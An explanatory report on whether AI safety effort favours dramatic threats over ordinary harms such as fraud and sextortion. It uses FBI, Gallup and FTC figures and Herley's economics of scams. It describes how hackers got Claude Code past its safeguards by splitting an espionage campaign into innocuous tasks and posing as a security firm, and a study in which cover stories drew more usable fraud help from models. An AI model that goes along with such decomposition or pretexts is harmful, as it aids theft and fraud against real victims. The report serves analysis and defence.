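# Dramatic Threats and Ordinary Harm: How AI Safety Effort Is Divided, and How It Should Be

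## What does it mean to say that safety effort follows dramatic threats?

AI companies and governments spend money, staff and computing time on keeping AI systems from doing harm. Some of this safety effort deals with accidents and systems that act against their makers' wishes. Another part deals with misuse, in which people use a model such as ChatGPT or Claude for crime, spying or making weapons. Critics often complain that the misuse work follows dramatic threats. They say that companies and officials prepare for rare, severe or technically impressive attacks, while most of the harm people have suffered so far comes from fraud, extortion and other abuse that takes little skill.

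Two events in 2025 strengthen the complaint. In September, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, noticed suspicious activity and traced it to a group that it judged with high confidence to be backed by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, a programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. To get round the model's training, the hackers split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. The security press covered the attack, for instance in The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber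 Espionage Campaign* (2025).

In the same year, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints of online crime. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the losses at $20.877 billion, about 85 percent of them from fraud such as fake investments, impostors' emails to businesses and bogus technical support. Hardly any of these frauds would make the news alone. The yearly total did get some coverage, as in Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), but it makes a less dramatic story than a break-in by a foreign power.

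The comparison makes the complaint look slightly stronger than it is. People who wrote to the FBI linked only $893 million of their losses to AI, though victims often cannot tell whether a model wrote the message that fooled them. Nobody has put a price on the stolen data, so only the fraud losses are counted in dollars. The AI-risk researcher Manheim also disputes how dramatic the hack was. In *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, he called Anthropic's account exaggerated because the "autonomous" hack was only partly automated.

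### The terms

In this report, a *dramatic threat* is one that draws attention because it is severe, novel or the work of a sophisticated attacker, whether or not it has yet done any harm. *Ordinary harm* is harm from common, repeated misuse that needs little skill, such as scams, extortion and fake sexual images. It is ordinary in the sense that it happens often and is easy to cause, but it can still be severe.

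Some cases are both dramatic threats and ordinary harms. If a threat counts as dramatic simply because it gets attention, then the claim that attention goes to dramatic threats is true by definition. To test the claim, we have to identify dramatic threats by their severity, their novelty or the attacker's skill, and then check where budgets, staff and tests went.

*Realised harm* is harm that has already happened and that someone could in principle count. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) makes a similar distinction between "incidents", which are actual harms, and "hazards", which are potential dangers. The count need not be in dollars. Sextortion, where a criminal threatens to publish sexual pictures of the victim, makes up a very small part of the FBI's loss figures relative to the number of people who report it, because victims mostly suffer fear and shame.

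*Expected harm* also covers harm that has not happened. It is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability, so a threat with no realised harm can still have a large expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 31000, a risk-management standard that advises organisations to rank risks roughly by expected harm and to put effort into them in proportion.

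*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools available. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers measure it. They give one group a model and another only a baseline such as the internet, then compare how well each group does the same task. For biological weapons, researchers often substitute a harmless task, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because studying the real one could break security laws or treaties. Uplift matters just as much for ordinary crime, although people bring it up less. If a fraudster has a chatbot write an email he could have written just as well himself, he gains no uplift, and making the model refuse would not have prevented the fraud. Realised harm *with* AI is therefore an upper limit on realised harm *because of* AI, which may be much lower.

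A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. ("Frontier" means the most capable current models.) Many frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company adds stronger security, limits on use and live monitoring. Frameworks are useful evidence of which dangers a company has promised to address, but weaker evidence of how it spends its money, since a firm can have a large anti-fraud team that it doesn't mention in its framework.

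### Skill, severity, numbers and timing

People who contrast the spies with the scammers tend to conflate four things: how skilled the attacker is, how bad the outcome is, how many people it affects, and whether it has happened yet. These vary separately in real cases, so the cases don't fit on a single scale from clever, devastating, still hypothetical attacks to crude, small, everyday ones.

A safety team would put state espionage near the top if it ranked threats by the attacker's sophistication, but much lower if it ranked them by the worst plausible outcome. The group that misused Claude was organised and technically able, and it wanted information. It harvested passwords, copied private data and had the model sort the data by intelligence value. Such theft can do lasting damage to a company or a government, but it is far less serious than mass death, which most spying does not aim to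 cause.

The novice with a pathogen is the reverse case. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Expertise is one of the barriers to making such weapons, and the fear is that a model lowers it for someone who could never have got past it alone. Some experts reply that the remaining barriers (equipment, regulated materials, difficult laboratory procedures) would still stop most novices. Either way, low-skill misuse is a different category from ordinary harm, and a company advised to worry more about unskilled attackers could reasonably respond by putting more effort into preventing biological weapons, for example by hiring more biologists.

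Ransomware, malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until the victim pays, is both an ordinary harm and a dramatic threat. It is common, and Bengio and colleagues note that underground markets now sell packaged AI tools and AI-generated ransomware to people who could not have written them. It can also be severe. The FBI names manufacturing, healthcare and government facilities as the critical sectors that the leading variants hit most, and a hospital that loses its systems may lose the ability to treat people. Official loss figures understate the damage because they normally leave out lost business, time, wages and equipment, and some victims report no loss at all. When researchers compare safety effort with harm, counting ransomware only as an ordinary harm or only as a dramatic threat can skew the whole comparison.

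The most severe threats may not be the ones with the most victims, because severity is judged by the worst single event and victims are counted across all events. California's lawmakers chose to measure single events. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or over a billion dollars of property damage, "arising from a single incident" of certain kinds. A hundred thousand separate scams that together cost two billion dollars would not qualify, because each falls far below the threshold.

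Saeri and colleagues asked their panel of 272 experts how likely whole categories of AI risk were to reach various levels of harm over five years. On their scale, a catastrophe begins at, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and many small losses can in principle add up to one. Internet crime losses at the level reported to the FBI in 2025 would total a little over $100 billion over five years, but the losses that victims linked to AI would total less than $5 billion. Whether scams are "catastrophic" therefore depends on whether one adds up the losses and how much of the total one attributes to AI. Manheim, looking at the same series of FBI reports, found the losses worrying but not catastrophic, "unless the risk changes".

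Both dramatic threats and ordinary harms can lie in the present or the future, although people often assume that the dramatic threats are future and the ordinary harms present, and much of the argument labels them "speculative" and "real". The espionage campaign was dramatic, and it has already happened. Manheim worries mainly about ordinary targets that are safe today only because nobody finds them worth the trouble: the unpatched email server, the ordinary person's accounts, the phone on a badly secured home network. If models make it easy to attack such targets, or to write a personal scam for each of millions of people, a great deal of ordinary harm is still to come, and a count of past losses will understate it just as it understates the risk from pathogens.

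### Three claims in one sentence

"Safety effort follows dramatic threats" can be a description, an explanation or a piece of advice. People switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, but each needs its own evidence.

The *descriptive claim* is that effort does go disproportionately to dramatic threats. Testing it requires measuring, for the same list of threats, how much harm each has done and how much effort each receives. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) come fairly close to this in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They collected model cards, which are short documents describing a model and its limits, from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and extracted the risks that developers had named in them. They then compared these with a repository of risks from academic and industry frameworks and with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI has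 done harm. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents. Developers and researchers both gave fraud and manipulation little attention.

This supports half of the descriptive claim. It shows that developers neglected an ordinary harm, but not in favour of anything dramatic, since they wrote mostly about bias and technical faults. Both measurements also have problems. Mentioning a risk on a model card takes almost no effort, so it is a poor stand-in for money or staff, and the cards date from 2024 and come from hobbyists as well as large companies. The incident database draws on media reports, so it may miss scams that no journalist covered and favours newsworthy harms, which is the same bias the complaint is about.

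There are also counterexamples. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested how far language models would help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests for much more dramatic dangers. The answer also depends on whose effort counts. The FBI's operations against investment scams reduce the same kind of harm, but no AI company would list them as safety work. AI companies could therefore spend most of their safety budgets on dramatic threats while society as a whole divides its effort fairly evenly.

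The *causal claim* is that bias or incentives explain the pattern. People may overrate vivid dangers, or companies and agencies may gain something by talking about them. The pattern alone does not establish this, because it could also have legitimate causes. One is division of labour. Bengio and colleagues deliberately narrowed their 2026 survey to risks at the frontier of AI capability because the science there is thinnest and other bodies cover the broader harms. Another is that the people in charge may have estimated expected harm and found it larger for the dramatic threats. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted put dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks of the next five years. A company that followed their ranking would seem drawn to dramatic threats even if it had no bias of its own.

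The experts could share the bias, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the estimates summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. A better test would be to hold a threat's expected harm fixed, vary how dramatic the threat is, and see whether people's priorities change. Failing that, one could look for decisions that changed with publicity when the evidence had not.

The *recommendation*, that effort should move towards ordinary harm, is the claim most people care about, but the descriptive claim supports it much less than they tend to suppose. Even if perfect data showed that nearly all realised harm comes from scams and nearly all effort goes to weapons, the weapons threat could still have the larger expected harm. Weapons may have caused little harm so far because the effort worked, or only because capable models are new. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence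 dilemma", because officials who act early may choose measures that do not work, while officials who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. A rule of spending in proportion to realised harm always resolves this dilemma in favour of waiting, without any argument for doing so.

To judge whether effort is misallocated, one would also need to know its *marginal return*, which is how much good the next unit of money or work would do. A big problem on which nobody can make progress may deserve less new money than a smaller one that is cheap to fix. Evidence that threats attract effort because they are dramatic would not settle the matter, since people can reach a sound allocation for bad reasons, and a vivid danger is sometimes also a large one. Even if effort matched past harm exactly, it could still be in the wrong place.

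Manheim's essay is a good example of a recommendation that does not depend on the number of deaths. He thinks the research evaluating misuse does not match the threats, and he wants more work on cyber defence. He grants that terrorism and engineered pathogens would each be more devastating than a cyberattack, but argues that they already get tremendous effort while little is being done about the insecurity of everyday systems. This argument about marginal returns is the right kind to make, though it could be wrong, since a great deal of effort on pathogens may still be too little. It also complicates the advice to AI companies, because many of the remedies he has in mind, such as audited code for operating systems and telephone networks that fraudsters cannot abuse, are not AI work.

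## How much harm does ordinary misuse of AI cause?

The FBI's complaint centre began labelling complaints that mention AI in its 2025 figures, which provide a rough official starting point. Victims linked $893 million in losses to AI, about 4 percent of the total. The label applied to 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints, or about 2 percent. The FBI did not record it in 2023 or 2024, so nobody can yet tell from these data how fast the AI share is growing.

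The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was about $39,900, against $20,700 for all complaints. About two-thirds of the gap comes from the kinds of crime involved. Investment fraud, in which criminals persuade people to put their savings into fake schemes, costs about $118,500 per complaint, far more than most other crimes. It makes up 19 percent of the AI complaints but only 7 percent of all complaints. If each type of crime in the AI complaints had cost victims its usual amount, the average loss would have been about $33,600. The rest of the gap may be an effect of AI, or people who lose more money may write longer, more detailed complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

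Investment fraud also accounts for most of the AI-linked losses, at $632 million, or about 7 percent of the $8.6 billion that people lost to all investment fraud. More dramatic AI frauds cost much less. Businesses reported losing $30 million to AI-assisted emails and calls from people posing as executives or suppliers, 1 percent of their losses to that kind of fraud. "Distress" calls, in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to beg a relative for money, cost victims just over $5 million. Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI, none with a reported loss.

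The label is crude because a complaint gets it if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This includes victims of a fake scheme that advertised an AI trading program, even if the criminals did not use AI, and misses victims who answered an email written by a model without suspecting that AI was involved. The label probably misses more cases than it wrongly includes. Only 0.4 percent of complaints about phishing (fraudulent messages that ask for passwords or payment details) mentioned AI, although language models are especially good at writing messages. The FBI takes the gap between $632 million and $8.6 billion as evidence that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

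### Why the totals differ

Other organisations' estimates of scam losses vary widely. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) is based on a survey of 5,173 American adults from the polling company's randomly recruited panel. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, adds up reports from nearly 180 sources. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* gives the FTC's total and an estimate that allows for unreported fraud. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) scales up the FBI's figures. For Britain, the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) gives a cost for fraud against both individuals and businesses.

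| Source | What the figure covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The Spokesman-Review, on the FTC | Reported consumer fraud, 2025 | $15.9 billion |
| FBI | Reported internet crime, 2025 | $20.9 billion |
| Gallup | Survey estimate of scam losses by US adults, 2025 | $68 billion (95% interval $33–114 billion) |
| Consumer Federation of America | FBI losses scaled up about sevenfold, 2025 | $148.2 billion |
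| The Spokesman-Review, on the FTC | Consumer fraud including unreported cases, 2024 | Up to $195.9 billion |
| Home Office | Economic and social cost of fraud, England and Wales, 2023–24 | At least £14.4 billion |

The two lowest American figures count only losses that people reported. Lois Greisman, the official who presented the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) to Congress, has described reported losses as a fraction of the real ones. Adding the two figures together would probably count some victims twice, because the FTC's network takes in reports from other government agencies and investment scams top both lists.

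Only 13 percent of the scams in Gallup's survey were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Most victims had told somebody, usually their bank, but 65 percent of all adults did not think they would know where to report a $5,000 scam. Three-quarters of the victims who reported to nobody thought a report would not help them get their money back.

People do report large losses more often. According to Gallup, 3 percent of scams that cost less than $125 reached the federal authorities, compared with 20 percent of those that cost $2,000 or more. This matters to anyone who scales up complaints. The overall reporting rate of 13 percent suggests multiplying reported losses by nearly eight, while the rate for large scams suggests multiplying by five. Five is the better guide, since scams of $2,000 or more must account for over four-fifths of the money in Gallup's data. The same pattern shows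 up in a comparison with the FBI. If Gallup is right that about 15 million adults lost money, then the FBI's 453,000 fraud complaints cover only about 3 percent of victims, yet the losses in those complaints equal about a quarter of Gallup's total. (The match is loose, because the FBI also counts businesses.)

The organisations also define losses differently. Gallup asked for the amount originally lost, even if the victim later got it back, and only for the household's most expensive scam of the year. It left out identity theft and card fraud unless the criminal had personally tricked someone. The British figure includes social as well as economic costs, so converting it into dollars would not make it comparable with the others. The two countries look more alike in the share of adults who were victims. Gallup found that 6 percent of American adults had lost money to a scam in 2025. The Home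 Office estimates that about 1 in 14 adults in England and Wales were victims of fraud, on a wider definition that includes cases with no financial loss.

The larger totals provide little information about AI. The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's $893 million. Multiplying the FBI's AI losses and its total losses by the same factor leaves the AI share at about 4 percent, so the larger number contains no new information about how often criminals use AI. The federation also describes the $6.3 billion as additional to the $148.2 billion, but the FBI total behind the $148.2 billion already includes the complaints that mention AI.

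Gallup's figure is more independent. Twelve percent of the scams in its survey involved AI or a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video), according to the people who described them. This is much higher than the FBI's 2 percent, likely in part because Gallup asked directly, while the FBI's label depends on a mention of AI in the complaint. Gallup's figure still depends on what victims could detect, and it comes from a small group, since 12 percent of the 472 respondents who described a scam is fewer than sixty people. It is also a share of scams rather than of money lost, so 12 percent of $68 billion would equal the AI-linked loss only if AI scams cost the same as other scams on average.

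### Why loss surveys tend to err upward

Older research also gives reason to distrust large estimates of this kind. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued that most cybercrime surveys are so fragile that their totals deserve no trust at all. A respondent who lost nothing can claim a loss of any size, but one who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500. Mistakes and lies therefore don't cancel out as they might in a survey of voting intentions.

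Scaling up then magnifies each mistake. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people to estimate losses in a population of 200 million. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. In a 2006 FTC survey of identity theft, the researchers threw out two implausible answers from a sample of about 5,000. Those answers would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, tripling it.

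Honest answers also make loss estimates unreliable, because a few victims suffer most of the losses. Florêncio and Herley suggest using the ratio of mean to median loss as a warning sign. The ratio for American household wealth, which is very unequal, is about 4, and they think anything higher calls for impractically large samples. Surveys also overestimate the share of people who are victims if victims are more likely than others to respond. When victims are rare, the overestimate is roughly proportional to that difference, so if victims are twice as likely to respond, the estimated share is about twice the true one.

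By these standards, Gallup's survey is better than the ones Florêncio and Herley criticized, but still shaky. Gallup published its method, a confidence interval and the median loss. Florêncio and Herley would discard any estimate published without a median or some other measure of concentration. The mean loss was $5,578, about 11 times the median of $500. Each respondent represents about 52,000 adults, so a single reported loss of $50,000, real or invented, adds about $2.6 billion to the estimated total. The interval of $33 billion to $114 billion accounts for sampling error, but not for exaggeration or for victims being more willing to respond than other people. If victims were twice as likely to respond, the true total would be nearer $34 billion.

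When Schneier (2012), in *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*, quoted an essay that made the same critique, several readers pointed out that a victim who hides a $25,000 loss cancels out a liar who invents one. They were right, and embarrassment gives fraud victims a good reason to hide losses. But hidden losses can at most reduce an estimate to zero, while invented losses can raise it without limit. The critique therefore shows that surveys can overestimate losses by more than they can underestimate them, but it doesn't prove that any particular survey is too high.

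It also applies much less to the FBI's total. The FBI does not scale up its complaints, so a false claim of $50,000 adds only $50,000 to the total. Since most victims never complain to the FBI, $21 billion is probably well below what Americans lost, and the true figure could easily be two or three times as high. Estimates above $100 billion depend heavily on the choice of multiplier.

### AI as a tool and AI as a cause

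Even a perfect count of frauds in which criminals used AI would overstate the harm that AI caused, because the criminals would have stolen some of the money anyway. Suppose they used AI in half of the $17.7 billion of fraud reported to the FBI, and that it raised their takings in those cases by a fifth (both fractions are invented). Without AI, they would have stolen about $7.4 billion instead of $8.9 billion, so AI would have caused about $1.5 billion of the losses. That is a sixth of the losses from fraud in which they used AI, but more than the $893 million that victims linked to AI. The FBI's $893 million figure could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of the losses AI has caused.

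Fraud losses reported to the FBI did not suddenly accelerate after ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, which is weak evidence that chatbots have not transformed fraud. Losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 145 percent, and from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or about 67 percent. The later rise is larger in dollars but smaller in percentage terms. Too much else changed in those years, including the pandemic and the spread of cryptocurrency, for these figures to settle the question. The British figures are no clearer, with the Home Office reporting a slight drop in fraud between 2019 and 2023, followed by a 36 percent rise in bank and credit account fraud by 2025.

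Another approach is to ask models for help with fraud and see how useful the answers are. A February 2026 UK AI Security Institute study by Mai and colleagues did this with fourteen text models. The researchers divided each of three crimes into six stages, from planning and research on the victim to avoiding detection and reaching more targets, and wrote two requests for each stage. Some versions of the requests stated the criminal purpose openly, while others gave a cover story, such as research for a security talk. This produced 20,088 evaluations. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 1 to 6 for "actionability", meaning how ready they were to use in a fraud.

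In 88.5 percent of cases the answer scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. About 6 percent scored 4 or more, meaning a criminal could have used the material immediately. Answers to innocent-sounding requests scored almost a point higher on average than answers to openly criminal ones. Two "uncensored" models, retrained not to refuse, reached 4 or more in 22.5 percent of cases. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, attributes nearly all the most useful answers to open models with weakened or missing safeguards. But in the paper itself, Mistral Medium, which had not been uncensored, did best at gathering information when requests sounded innocent.

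These results suggest that refusals work fairly well against a criminal who makes little effort, but they are weaker evidence about uplift. A refusal scores 1 however much the model knows, so a low average can reflect good safeguards, poor ability or both. A criminal can also avoid the safeguards by downloading an uncensored model. Mai and colleagues had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, and relied instead on experts to judge what a search would have found. They tried only simple ways to get around safeguards, and the newest models they tested date from 2025.

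The most important limit is that the study covered only text. The researchers note that much of the AI-related fraud on record involves fake pictures and video, but they did not test these or cloned voices. A fraudster can usually write a passable email without AI, but hardly anyone can imitate a stranger's daughter on the telephone without it. If AI substantially helps criminals, it most likely does so by faking voices and faces.

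The study could also have missed uplift in text, because it tested whether models give criminals useful information and materials, and many scams need labour more than information. The FBI describes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, as largely the work of criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to run the scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) uses interviews with 145 insiders to examine whether such organisations could hand the work to models. It also compares a model with a human operator at winning a stranger's trust over seven days, and concludes that models can pass as human in long, friendly exchanges. Safeguards did not catch this use, because each message is harmless by itself.

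If a scam gang merely replaces a trafficked worker with a model, the victim loses the same money as before, so the loss involves AI but AI didn't cause it. If the model lets the gang hold ten times as many conversations, AI causes much of the extra loss. This difference matters more than the percentage of scams that involve AI, but none of the loss figures separate the two cases.

### Harm that money does not measure

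The national dollar total of scam losses doesn't show how much hardship they cause, because a $500 loss adds the same amount whoever bears it. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, and 46 percent of victims described the scam as a moderate or severe financial hardship. Among households earning less than $80,000 a year, the figure was 58 percent.

It leaves out the distress. In Gallup's survey, 73 percent of people whose household had been scammed said it had harmed their mental health or wellbeing, and 28 percent called the effect very negative. Even when the victim was someone else in the household, 65 percent reported some harm to themselves. The Home Office cites a survey in which 92 percent of fraud victims had emotional or mental health symptoms and 57 percent had physical ones. The gap between 73 and 92 percent means little, because the two surveys asked different questions and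 a symptom can pass without lasting damage. The Home Office also notes that psychological harm does not always match the amount of money lost.

Sextortion shows that money can be a poor measure of harm. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of it in 2025, about 7 percent of all complaints, and passed more than 5,700 of them, all involving minors, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Victims who gave their age lost $44 million, about 0.2 percent of the national total. Those under twenty lost an average of $115 each, while those aged sixty or over lost about $2,430. Ranking harm by money would count one older victim as much as twenty-one younger ones, though few people would say the younger victims suffer less.

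Only some of these cases involve AI, and the FBI does not say how many. Across all kinds of extortion, 1,764 of 89,129 complaints mentioned AI. But the case for AI as a cause may be stronger for sextortion than for most fraud. Sextortion usually begins when a criminal persuades someone to send a sexual picture. With an image model, a criminal can make a convincing one from an ordinary photograph, even if the victim never sent anything. Faking pictures used to take skill and time, and a schoolchild who wanted to humiliate a classmate rarely had both. In such a case there may be no demand for money, so the harm would not appear in figures for financial losses.

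Child abuse material is the hardest to count this way. In 2025 the FBI applied its label for sexual abuse or exploitation of children to 7,239 complaints, of which 214 also mentioned AI. Those figures count complaints, and a single offender can generate thousands of AI-made images. A child whose face appears in one may never find out, so many cases will produce no complaint. The 214 complaints also reported only $9,866 in losses altogether, about half the average loss in a single internet crime complaint.

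## Why do cheap attacks on many people pay?

Most people who commit fraud and extortion online want to make money, which limits what they can afford to do. Herley, a Microsoft researcher who also co-wrote the critique of loss surveys, uses this limit in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* to explain why few internet users are harmed in a given year, even though most leave many gaps in their security. Security engineers often imagine an attacker who keeps trying until something works, so that anyone who leaves a gap will lose, but there are too few attackers for that. About two billion people were online when Herley wrote, so even two million criminals would have had a thousand potential victims each.

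### What an attack has to earn

A criminal must choose a target, get access to something valuable and turn that access into money. The business lasts only if

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain per attack, counting the attacks that fail, and C is the average cost, including the work of finding victims and collecting the money.

Getting money out of a bank account is often harder than getting into the account. Banks can reverse most transfers once they notice a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule" to receive the money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. The mule often doesn't know where the money came from. A mule can handle one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce, so a thief with a million passwords and ten mules can empty perhaps twenty accounts. Herley thinks this is why stolen passwords reportedly sell for a tiny fraction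 of the money in the accounts.

Many attacks that would work never happen because they would cost more than they bring in. Knowing the name of a stranger's dog might be enough to guess the stranger's password, but finding out the dogs' names for a million strangers would cost far more than those strangers' accounts are worth.

The attacks that do pay are mostly scalable, which means their cost hardly rises with the number of people attacked. In Herley's notation, C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), so doubling the number of targets costs far less than twice as much. Mass phishing emails and self-spreading viruses are examples. The cost of a targeted attack grows in proportion to the number of victims, because each one takes separate work. Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that targeting nearly any ordinary person is a waste of effort, because a targeted attacker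 reaches far fewer victims and so needs each to be worth much more than average, and must also be able to tell who those people are.

Scalable attacks have drawbacks too. A message sent to millions of people also reaches the companies that block such messages and rival criminals who can copy it. Many scams are also scalable only at the start. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but until recently a person had to answer the replies.

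### Why rare victims are so hard to find

Herley calls a person "viable" for a particular attack if attacking them would yield a profit. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), he works out what happens when viable people are rare. If a fraction d of the population is viable, attacking everyone pays only when

d > C / (G + C)

where G is now the net gain from a viable victim and C is the cost of an attempt. If 1 percent of people are viable, a success has to bring in 99 times what an attempt costs.

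When attacking everyone would lose money, the criminal has to pick targets by visible signs such as a job title or an address. Because these signs are imperfect, a stricter selection wastes fewer attempts but misses more viable targets, meaning people who would have paid. Herley works through a case where a success gains nine times the cost of an attempt and the criminal can tell a viable target from a non-viable one in 90 percent of such pairs. The table applies his results to a million people, with an invented cost of $100 per attempt.

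| | 1 in 10 people is viable | 1 in 100 people is viable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viable people worth attacking | 81.8% | 34% |
| Share of non-viable people attacked by mistake | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Victims | 81,800 | 3,400 |
| Profit | $57 million | $1.8 million |

In one of Herley's cases, viable people become ten times rarer, and the number of victims falls 24-fold and the profit about 32-fold. The criminal has fewer viable people to find, and he also misses more of them because he has to be choosier about whom he attacks. The effect grows as viable people become rarer. In another case, going from one viable person in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold.

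One of Herley's illustrations overstates the problem. Suppose that when 1 person in 100 is viable, someone who shows a certain sign has a 90 percent chance of being viable. Herley says the same sign gives only a 0.09 percent chance when 1 in 100,000 is viable, but he uses an approximation that breaks down at high probabilities. The exact formula gives about 0.9 percent, which is still far too low for a criminal who needs one attempt in twenty to succeed.

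### When a personal attack costs a dollar

The less an attack costs, the less each success must bring in to make a profit. Suppose a criminal spends $1,000 per target on researching the person, posing as a colleague or a bank, and keeping up the conversation until the target pays or gives up. If 5 percent of attempts work, the criminal makes an average of 20 attempts per success, so each success must bring in over $20,000. If AI cuts the cost to $1 per target and the success rate stays the same, each success needs to bring in just over $20.

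At the old price of $1,000 per attempt, only companies and rich people are worth attacking. Suppose a victim would lose $500, the median loss in Gallup's survey, and one attempt in 20 works. The criminal then loses an average of $975 per attempt at the old price, but makes $24 if each attempt costs $1. At $1, he would still make a little if only one attempt in 400 worked.

The $1 attack still counts as targeted under Herley's definition, because attacking two victims costs twice as much as attacking one. But for ordinary people, the cost per victim matters more than how the total grows with the number of victims. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) describe how attackers used to choose between putting a lot of work into one valuable target and putting very little into each of millions. A language model may end that choice by letting them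 put a lot of work into each of millions.

Generating the message costs much less than $1. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the price of an email tailored to one person's social media posts at $0.002 to $0.004. Building the system costs more. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimated that development would take 260 hours of an engineer's time, or about $16,120, and found that AI became more profitable than human experts for groups of around 5,000 people. Spread over 5,000 targets, the development cost is about $3.20 each, and it falls as the criminal reuses the system.

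Talking to each victim used to be the expensive part of a scam. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) asked ten models to play a seller who offers free patio furniture and wants $70 for delivery in advance, or half now and half later. The instructions never called it a scam. The buyer paid in 61 percent of 1,200 conversations, but models also played the buyers, so this doesn't measure how often real people would pay. Running both sides of the conversations cost at most $18 in total, or 1.5 cents per conversation. A scammer who collected $35 from one conversation in 2,300 would cover the bill for the models.

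The attacker would have other expenses, however. Squire left out the work of setting up marketplace accounts, listings and payment accounts, and cheap text doesn't make money mules easier to recruit. If each success in the invented example also required a $50 payment to a mule, the break-even point would be $70 rather than $20, and most of that would be the cost of collecting the money.

Models may also help criminals collect money from victims. Ransomware attackers make the same threat to everyone because they don't have time to search a million stolen hard drives for something more valuable. Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Without human help, a model found evidence of an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Searching all the emails for passwords, card numbers and social security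 numbers cost about $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models, or less than a dollar per employee.

The weakest assumption in the example is that the success rate stays at 5 percent. If one criminal can contact everyone for $1 each, so can his competitors, and people who get ten convincing approaches a week will learn to distrust them. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found members of cybercrime forums already discussing how exposure to automated content was making potential victims of romance fraud more suspicious. Some argued that automation made real human contact more valuable. Forum talk is weak evidence about profits, but the mechanism fits Herley's model, in which wariness makes viable victims rarer. A tenfold drop in the success rate would raise the break-even point of the $1 attack from $20 to $200, which would spare people with between $20 and $200 to lose but not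 the person with $500.

### Why some scammers send implausible messages

The classic scam email promises a share of a fortune stuck in Nigeria if the reader first pays some fees. On one website that collects such emails, 51 percent named Nigeria and another 34 percent named some other West African country. Almost everyone has heard of this scam, so a scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would presumably choose a country outside the region.

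Herley argues that scammers tell absurd stories to put off people who would reply but never pay. Emails are nearly free to send, but each reply starts a correspondence that may take weeks. The worst outcome for the scammer is someone who is fooled for a while and then backs out before paying. People who reply despite the absurd story are unusually likely to pay.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails because the format is familiar and easy to use, and make little from them, while better stories earn more. The objection is fair, because Herley shows only that an absurd message could be the most profitable one, not that it is or that scammers choose it for that reason.

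If he is right, cheap automated conversation should give attackers less reason to send absurd messages. In this invented example, a plausible email draws many more replies and somewhat more victims, each of whom loses $500.

| | Absurd email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 10,000 |
| Victims who pay $500 | 10 | 30 |
| Profit at $20 per conversation | $3,000 | −$185,000 |
| Profit at 2 cents per conversation | $4,998 | $14,800 |

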